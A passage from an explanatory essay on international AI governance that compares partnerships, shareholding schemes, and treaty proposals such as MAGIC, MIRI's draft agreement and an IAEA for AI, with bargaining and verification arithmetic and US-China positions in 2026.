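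The blueprint expected five European gigafactories to provide at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. The European Commission opened the tender only on 30 July 2026, and Brookings does not expect the first sites to operate until about mid-2028. If all five were running by then and each new chip was worth four H100s, they would add the equivalent of 2 million H100s. The American total would reach about 7 million by mid-2028 if it doubled every year from October 2025, and about 21 million if it tripled. Europe would then have between a tenth and nearly a third as much as the United States, a big improvement on 7%. But private investors are supposed to provide most of the money, and they will want to rent the chips to paying customers.

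#### American chips

The plan also depends on the United States, the country it is meant to make members independent of. The blueprint's notes assume that members can keep buying advanced chips, many of them from American companies. Noetra's planned cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

Two earlier European projects also relied on American technology. The sponsors of the Symphonie satellite needed an American rocket and got one only on terms that ruled out commercial use. The first Airbus flew with American engines, and Airbus still became a serious competitor to Boeing. Nvidia, like the engine maker, wants to sell, but the US government restricts chip exports much more readily than it ever restricted exports of airliner engines.

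Brookings expects a hostile US reaction even to a modest coalition. Washington could attach conditions to chip licences, tighten the rules on cloud services or use its security relationships to discourage members. In August 2026 Reuters reported a draft State Department letter to the 35 governments that had signed June's statement on AI opportunity. The draft described Pax Silica as incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Its immediate target was the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 founding members, but the wording could also cover a partnership of allies. Reuters could not establish whether Washington would send the letter.

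Brookings recommends stockpiling chips, supporting Samsung and Japan's Rapidus, and designing software that can move between suppliers. It accepts that these measures would not close the gap, but they would make it harder for one government to stop the most important services.

### Whether second best is enough

A partnership can improve its members' terms without catching up to the leader. In the bargaining example used earlier, the leader could get 60 alone and the others 10, so Nash's rule gave the others 25 of the 100 they could all produce together. Suppose a second-best model raises the others' outside option to 20 and leaves the leader's at 60. The surplus falls to 20, and the others' share rises to 30. Any improvement in their outside option raises their share by half as much. If maintaining the model costs them more than 5 a year, they need another reason to have it.

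The obvious reason for members to build their own model is that they can use it. A ministry with its own model could have kept working when the United States cut off foreign access in June 2026, even if that model was a year out of date. A working model also gives members more leverage than a plan to build one, because they benefit from it while talks continue. Under the other version of the theory, where members can only threaten to walk out, raising the value of their alternative from 10 to 20 would not change their share, because they were already getting 40.

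However, the partnership's model has to be better than the models its members can download for free. Brookings points out that Chinese open-weight models are close to the frontier and very cheap, which weakens the case for spending billions on another general-purpose model. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open source AI critical for middle powers global standing* argues that middle powers can compete without frontier models of their own.

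Abecassis and colleagues reply that licences can forbid important uses, such as military ones, and that governments may stop developers from releasing the weights of more dangerous models. Nobody can take back a copy that a state already has, so the danger concerns future models. The partnership is therefore insurance against the end of open releases. It looks wasteful while good free models keep appearing, but if governments waited until the releases stopped, they would probably have too little time to start one.

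The disadvantage of a second-best model also depends on its use. A model six months behind can translate documents, help run a hospital or write most software. In cybersecurity, it may miss flaws that an attacker with the best model will find, and allies cared most about cybersecurity during the access dispute. A partnership whose models stayed behind would protect its members from losing ordinary services, but they would still have to ask Washington for the models most important to their security.

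#### Adding another racer

Critics can also object that the partnership would add a competitor to a dangerous race. In *Racing to the Precipice*, when enmity was greatest, disaster was more likely with five teams than with two. A partnership would take researchers and chips from existing laboratories, whose governments might respond by pushing them to go faster.

The blueprint answers that a public project has no shareholders to satisfy and could pursue reliability instead of scale. If researchers prefer to work somewhere responsible, other laboratories may have to become more careful to keep them. Members with different interests would also find it harder to agree to withhold the technology from everyone else.

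This is plausible for a partnership that stays clearly behind. But the closer it got to the frontier, the more leverage its members would gain and the more reason the leader would have to cut corners. A public laboratory with a chance of winning might not stay patient either, especially if its governments had spent tens of billions of euros on it. The founders could reduce the danger by promising not to train models more capable than those already in use elsewhere. Their own model would still keep most of its value as a fallback. Brookings' plan largely avoids the problem because it focuses on industrial systems and would use other developers' models where that was safe and cheaper.

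### Buying shares

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) bases his model on existing companies. One or more of them would develop AGI under rules set by the host government, probably the United States, and investors from around the world could own shares in them. Bostrom describes this as close to the status quo. He does not claim great confidence in it, but wants people to compare it with more ambitious plans.

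In his fullest example, a single American company, AGI Corp, sells shares to individuals, pension funds and governments, including those of US rivals. Any one country's holdings might be limited to 20%. All shares earn profits, but class A shares carry one vote, class B shares 10 and class C shares 1,000. Anyone can buy class A. Classes B and C might go only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with class C for the founders and other key parties.

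The numbers of votes per share are only illustrative, but they show how much ownership and control can differ. Suppose there are 900 class A shares, 90 class B and 10 class C. Together they carry 900 + 900 + 10,000 = 11,800 votes. The class C holders own 1% of the company and have 85% of the votes, while a foreign fund with 200 class A shares owns 20% of the company and has 1.7% of the votes. Bostrom would ideally like votes to be widely held too. But he suggests in a note that the United States could offer class C shares to countries that copy its export controls, which would make the charter another source of American leverage.

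#### Advantages over a joint state project

A plan based on shares in the leading companies needs no treaty, and private investors can provide the money. Bostrom expects a CERN-like project to be slow, expensive and hard to protect from spies. He also thinks current AI companies and their investors would be more likely to support a plan that keeps them in business. A project modelled on Intelsat would have some of the same problems as a CERN-like one.

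He also argues that American property law protects foreigners better than an international agreement would. The United States cut Britain off from nuclear technology in 1946 despite its wartime promises. Even a treaty ratified by the Senate gives foreign governments little protection in American courts if Congress later passes a conflicting law. But the Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property, and foreign shareholders can sue.

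Finally, Bostrom compares the fairness of his plan with that of an American state project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. If Americans, 4.2% of the world's people, shared a national project equally and nobody else had a stake, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90–0.92 for world share ownership. Both distributions are extremely unequal, and poor countries would get very little under either plan unless someone bought shares for them.

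#### What the host government can still do

Foreign shareholders would depend on American restraint. Washington could stop AGI Corp from selling its best models abroad, as Bostrom acknowledges, without changing who owns the company. In a similar case, Norwegians lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 along with everyone else, even though Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns about 1% of both Alphabet and Amazon, which own part of Anthropic. Iran's stake in Eurodif was a more extreme case, since it brought no fuel and, for a time, no dividends.

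The constitutional protection is limited here because it applies when a government takes property, and an export ban can make an investment less useful without taking it. Bostrom lists other exceptions, including laws that let the United States freeze foreign assets in an emergency. A government could also reduce shareholders' returns through taxes. At the current federal rate of 21%, the US Treasury would collect $21 of every $100 in taxable profit before shareholders received anything. A country with 20% of the shares would then be entitled to 20% of the remaining $79, or $15.80.

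Bostrom's main reply is that if rich and influential Americans own shares in AGI Corp, they will use their political influence to resist any attempt to seize it. This should work against nationalisation, which would hurt every shareholder. It would do less to prevent a measure aimed only at foreigners, such as a forced sale of their shares at a low price, from which American shareholders might even profit.

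For further protection, he suggests placing data centres and intellectual property abroad, and requiring regular signed messages from a group of countries to keep the American data centres running. No single country could shut them down, but two-thirds of the group might be able to. These measures have the same weaknesses as in Forethought's plan, and asking the US government to accept them would remove much of what makes Open Global Investment easy to adopt.

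He also asks critics to compare his plan with the likely alternatives, not with an ideal world government. Foreign investors would clearly be better off with shares than with a purely American state project. Whether shares are also better than an allied project that gives each member the model weights depends on what a state wants.

| | A partnership's own model | Shares in the leading companies |
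|---|---|---|
| Control | Members set the training rules, within limits set by chip suppliers | Usually a small fraction of the votes |
| Access | Secure for existing models if members hold the weights | None beyond what other customers get |
| Income | Uncertain, and costs come first | Dividends and gains if the companies succeed |
| Influence on the leading state | Better alternatives in negotiations | Some, if American shareholders want the same thing |

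Shares work best as insurance against losing income to foreign AI companies. If automation moves profits from Germany to California, a German pension fund that owns part of the Californian company recovers some of the money. A partnership is better insurance against losing access to the companies' AI. A government could do both, but if it buys newly issued shares, it finances the companies whose lead worries it. Buying existing shares from other investors mostly avoids this.

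## Proposed designs: bodies that restrict or monopolise dangerous development

Partnerships and shareholdings would both give more states a part in frontier AI. Other designs aim to reduce its dangers, and would empower an international body to limit frontier training or to be the only one doing it. The leading states would give up the most under such limits, because a country that trains no frontier models loses little by promising not to. Each design therefore has to give the leading states a reason to sign.

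### The proposals of 2023

Ho and colleagues divided the international work on AI among four possible institutions:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would establish what scientists agree on about risks and opportunities, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor compliance.
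- A Frontier AI Collaborative would bring governments and companies together to spread access to advanced AI.
- An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the models and computing power to study how to make AI safe.

The Collaborative and the Safety Project come closest to being consortia, but both would depend on whoever already has the technology. Ho and colleagues warn that the Safety Project might not get good enough access to models, and that it might not be worth taking safety researchers away from the leading laboratories. It is unclear why anyone would join the Governance Organization. Ho and colleagues suggest access to jointly held AI as a reward, but this would matter least to a state that already has the best models.

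*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a body that would be the only institution in the world allowed to build advanced AI. MAGIC's members would ban all other training runs above a limit, which the paper suggests setting at 10<sup>24</sup> operations. OpenAI had already used about 20 times that much to train GPT-4. Cloud companies would enforce the ban in each member's territory, and members would refuse to export AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to states that stayed out or broke the rules.

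MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as existing ones, and build stronger models only after proving the first ones safe. Its researchers would work in a closed facility, disconnected from the internet, in a neutral country such as Singapore, so that the leading state would not have the advantage of hosting the computers. Every signatory would share the benefits, starting with scientific results such as new medicines, but only a few selected researchers would see the most advanced work. Most members would be much like minority shareholders in Eurodif, who were entitled to a share of the output but did not know how it was produced.

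The MAGIC proposal has no voting rule. *Taking control* (2023), a broader plan that includes MAGIC, leaves world leaders and AI experts to determine when further development is safe. A member that loses a vote in most consortia can build or buy the technology elsewhere, but MAGIC's members could not, so whoever controlled its votes would decide whether anyone built more advanced AI.

Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly set aside political feasibility. They imagine that the United States and a few other countries would first ban large training runs at home, then negotiate a treaty that builds on those bans. The leading country would stop before bargaining, the reverse of the Baruch Plan, which would have let the United States keep its bombs until the last stage.

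A later proposal, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), would give a network of national safety institutes the authority to halt development, but only if it found the risks unacceptable. A government that trusts its own companies could sign this in the hope of never having to stop. But it would still give foreign testers power over its most valuable firms. The existing testing network has no authority over any developer.

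### The draft agreement on superintelligence

In November 2025 a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). MIRI is a research group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Under the proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence until it can proceed safely, which could take decades. People could still use today's AI.

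The agreement would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so training a new model on that scale would be illegal. Forethought's draft treaty has a limit a thousand times higher.

Nobody could keep chips outside a monitored facility if they exceeded the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. At 40% of full speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the 10<sup>24</sup> limit. A hidden cluster of 10,000, under 1% of what the United States had in October 2025, would take less than three days. The agreement therefore depends on finding nearly all the chips. Intelligence agencies and police would look for them using sales records, electricity use,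 inspections and whistleblowers.

Better algorithms let developers train a stronger model with the same amount of computing, so the coalition would ban some research as well as count chips. It would enforce the ban partly by interviewing researchers. The ban is the hardest part of the agreement to check, because a laboratory can hide an idea far more easily than a data centre. Scher and colleagues accept that new development methods could make the agreement less effective.

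Surveying data centres to find chips would also show each side what to attack if the deal collapsed. The Baruch Plan's proposed survey of uranium had the same problem. The danger is smaller now than it was for the Soviet Union, because both countries have nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

#### How other states would enter

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. The coalition therefore has to include almost everyone.

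They expect that most governments would join once they understood the risks. Others might join for benefits such as security and access to computing for permitted uses. Against those that still refused, the coalition could use export controls, sanctions, visa bans and, as a last resort, disruption of the forbidden project. In a talk on the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher included destroying infrastructure as a possible measure. A small state would then have a very poor alternative to joining, much as in Gruber's account of go-it-alone power.

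#### Should the rules follow existing power?

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It could later admit states with significant power or particular leverage over AI. Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects geopolitical reality. A halt would fail if either country stayed out, and neither is likely to join a body that could outvote it on a matter so important to its security. A small council could also change the limits quickly when algorithms improved.

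If the two founders had equal votes, each could block any decision. On the Shapley-Shubik index, each would have 50% of the power and all other states would have none. Admitting a third member under unanimity would cut each founder's share to 33%, and under simple majority the founders would lose their vetoes. They would have little reason to admit any state whose cooperation they could get without giving it a seat.

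Americans and Chinese are about a fifth of the world's people. Everyone else would have to obey limits on chips and research without a vote on the limits or on when the halt ended, although a disaster would kill them too. Washington and Beijing could agree to resume development after every other country had spent years under monitoring and had no frontier developers left. This is a severe form of the commitment problem, because obeying the agreement would weaken the states that most needed protection from the United States and China.

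One reply is that the realistic alternative is an uncontrolled race, in which those states would have no vote either. The training limits would at least also bind the two leading states, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement creates some risk of authoritarian control, but think the current course creates more.

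The argument from power makes a convincing case for two vetoes but a much weaker one for a council of two. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea all have companies in the supply chain that the coalition would have to track, so they already have the "specific leverage" that the proposal mentions. The charter could keep both vetoes and also require most other members to agree before anyone lifted the halt. That would protect the other members where they have most to lose, without slowing urgent decisions to tighten the limits.

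### An IAEA and an NPT for AI

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (written in 2024, published in July 2025) proposes regulating frontier training without banning it. Governments would first require their own companies to assess risks before a large training run, secure the model weights, report their use of big data centres, and pass safety tests before release. An International AI Agency would then check that each country's system worked, beginning with joint evaluations and ending with inspections of data centres.

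A Secure Chips Agreement would supply the incentive by allowing only countries whose regulation the agency had certified to import the most advanced chips. Members would give each chip a unique identity in a registry, record who owned it, carry out random audits and eventually build controls into the chips.

In return for their restraint, states that don't lead in AI could buy the best chips and share in the research, access and other benefits that the agency promoted. In one respect this is a better offer than the real NPT made, because a member could still build frontier models if it regulated them properly. A country with no such ambitions would give up almost nothing. The incentive would also last, since chips age and every member would soon want new ones.

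Belfield points out that the AI chip supply chain is even more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each export-controlled nuclear good has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three companies. Expulsion would therefore hurt, but the real power would lie with the few governments that can stop those companies from exporting, whatever voting rule the agency had.

The United States would be the hardest member to discipline. When Belfield wrote, an executive order required American developers to report large training runs. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and the testing and audits his administration has since arranged are voluntary. Under a strict reading of the plan, the agency might have to refuse to certify the United States. Taiwan would then have to withhold American-designed chips from the United States, which it relies on for protection.

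### How the designs compare

| Term | MAGIC | Superintelligence agreement | International AI Agency and Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Open to every state, with a small group of vetted researchers | The United States and China first, then as many states as possible | States that regulate frontier AI at home |
| Votes and control | No voting rule | An Executive Council, initially of two | The agency certifies, and chip exporters enforce |
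| Verification | Cloud companies' records and mutual checks | Chip tracking, inspectors in data centres, interviews, intelligence | Usage reports, inspections and a chip registry |
| Benefits | All signatories share the results | Existing AI, security and computing for permitted uses | Advanced chips, research and access |
| Response to violations | No chips or chipmaking equipment | Sanctions, visa bans and finally disruption | No advanced chips |

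All three designs treat chips as the main point of control, so they would be less effective if developers learned to build dangerous models with far less computing power. MAGIC would respond by repeatedly lowering its computing limit, which would extend the ban to more and more ordinary work.

In November 2026, the legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael Kelly published a two-part case for restraint between the United States and China. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. If so, the leader needs only good evidence that the other side is complying, not a side payment, to sign. Just Security's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) proposes a model based on constraints that states can verify, report and audit.

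### Verification when cheating could be decisive

Game theorists don't agree that restraint is rational. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, starts with a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both sabotage each other.

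Much of the disagreement is about how much a state would gain by cheating undetected. Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 50 and would end up with 20 if the others caught it cheating. It will comply only if the chance of detection is high enough to make cheating worth less than 50 on average.

| Value of cheating without detection | Chance of detection that deters it |
|---|---|
| 40 | None needed |
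| 60 | 25% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 94% |

In the first row, a state will hold back if it expects the other to do so, but may still race if it expects the other to cheat. The other rows are closer to Root's game. Inspectors who catch three cheats in four would deter cheating for a prize of 100 but not for a prize of 500. A Lowy Institute essay explains that the prize in AI might be so large relative to the danger because the winner alone would gain supremacy, while the risk of extinction is shared by everyone.

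The table also assumes that the others can still punish a cheat after catching it. A state that already had superintelligence might be beyond punishment, so inspectors have to detect cheating before a state gets that far. This is harder with the leader, because it has less left to do. If inspectors need six months to find a secret project, they will catch a follower that is a year from success but miss a leader that is three months away. The other members should therefore insist on inspecting the leader most closely, even though it has the most secrets to protect.

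*Verification for International AI Governance* is fairly optimistic that a few years of serious work could make verification technically feasible. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* is less optimistic. Its test case is a US-Chinese agreement to declare every training run above a certain size in advance. Each extra check may expose valuable secrets, but limiting what inspectors see leaves doubts about compliance that domestic opponents can use to demand more checks. AI that helps inspectors detect violations would also help them infer information they weren't meant to learn.

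Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The two sides would then have less to agree on in advance, but each would still have to know that the other had seen a warning sign and had braked. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* reports that when an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, he said he did not know, because China might carry on.

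### American and Chinese positions

The two governments have agreed on very little so far. During Joe Biden's presidency, they both committed to keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons and held one official dialogue on AI, in Switzerland, according to China Books Review's *Before parity*.

Trump and Xi met in Washington for three days in September 2026. A week earlier, *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (PBS News, 2026) reported that AI governance was likely to be on the agenda and that each country saw the other as the problem. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower frontier development that month. Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted his position even with Xi's.

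Two days after the summit coverage, Trump told reporters why he would not combine efforts with China. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, adding that the United States was ahead "by a lot" and would stay ahead, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). On 29 September he gave another reason, saying that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), published on 2 October, reported this refusal alongside the voluntary accord he had just announced with six American companies.

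When Asia-Pacific leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump still opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

Trump's reasoning fits the bargaining models, in which the side that is ahead gains little by settling now if it expects to stay ahead. *Before parity* reaches the opposite conclusion, largely because it is less confident that the US lead will last. It argues that China may catch up, so the United States has only a narrow window in which to shape the rules.

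Xi's offer is harder to judge, because a state that is behind has an obvious interest in slowing the leader, and Xi has made his appeal without having to accept inspectors. Chatham House considers enforceable agreements politically untenable for both countries at present. It thinks China cannot accept outside access to confidential weights and training processes, and that the American preference for shielding companies from regulation is an equal obstacle. When Scher and colleagues published their proposed agreement in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still wrote that the political will for it did not exist.

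#### Which side would a slowdown favour?

American critics and supporters of a deal make nearly opposite assumptions about China. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, an essay for the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that a slowdown would help China because China is behind and would try to speed up while others held back. They also object that AI is a general-purpose capability, which inspectors cannot count and cap like missiles. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) expect China to refuse any deal on the pace of development that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal.

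Each fear applies to a different kind of limit. Suppose American models score 100 on some measure of capability and Chinese models score 70. If both countries freeze development, China stays 30 points behind for as long as the agreement lasts. If the agreement only forbids scores above 100, China can legally catch up and erase the American lead. The MIRI draft is closer to a freeze, because each side could keep using its existing models but neither could train large new ones. Scher and colleagues nonetheless list giving up the American lead among its drawbacks.

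A negotiated limit could fall between the two, for example by letting China close part of the gap under inspection. The United States would be more likely to consider this if the gap were already small. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that a truce makes more sense as a contest for powerful military technology gets closer, since cooperation could help both countries reach transformative AI at about the same time. However, some race models predict that rivals will cut more corners if they discover they are close, so negotiating a truce may be most dangerous when a truce makes the most sense.
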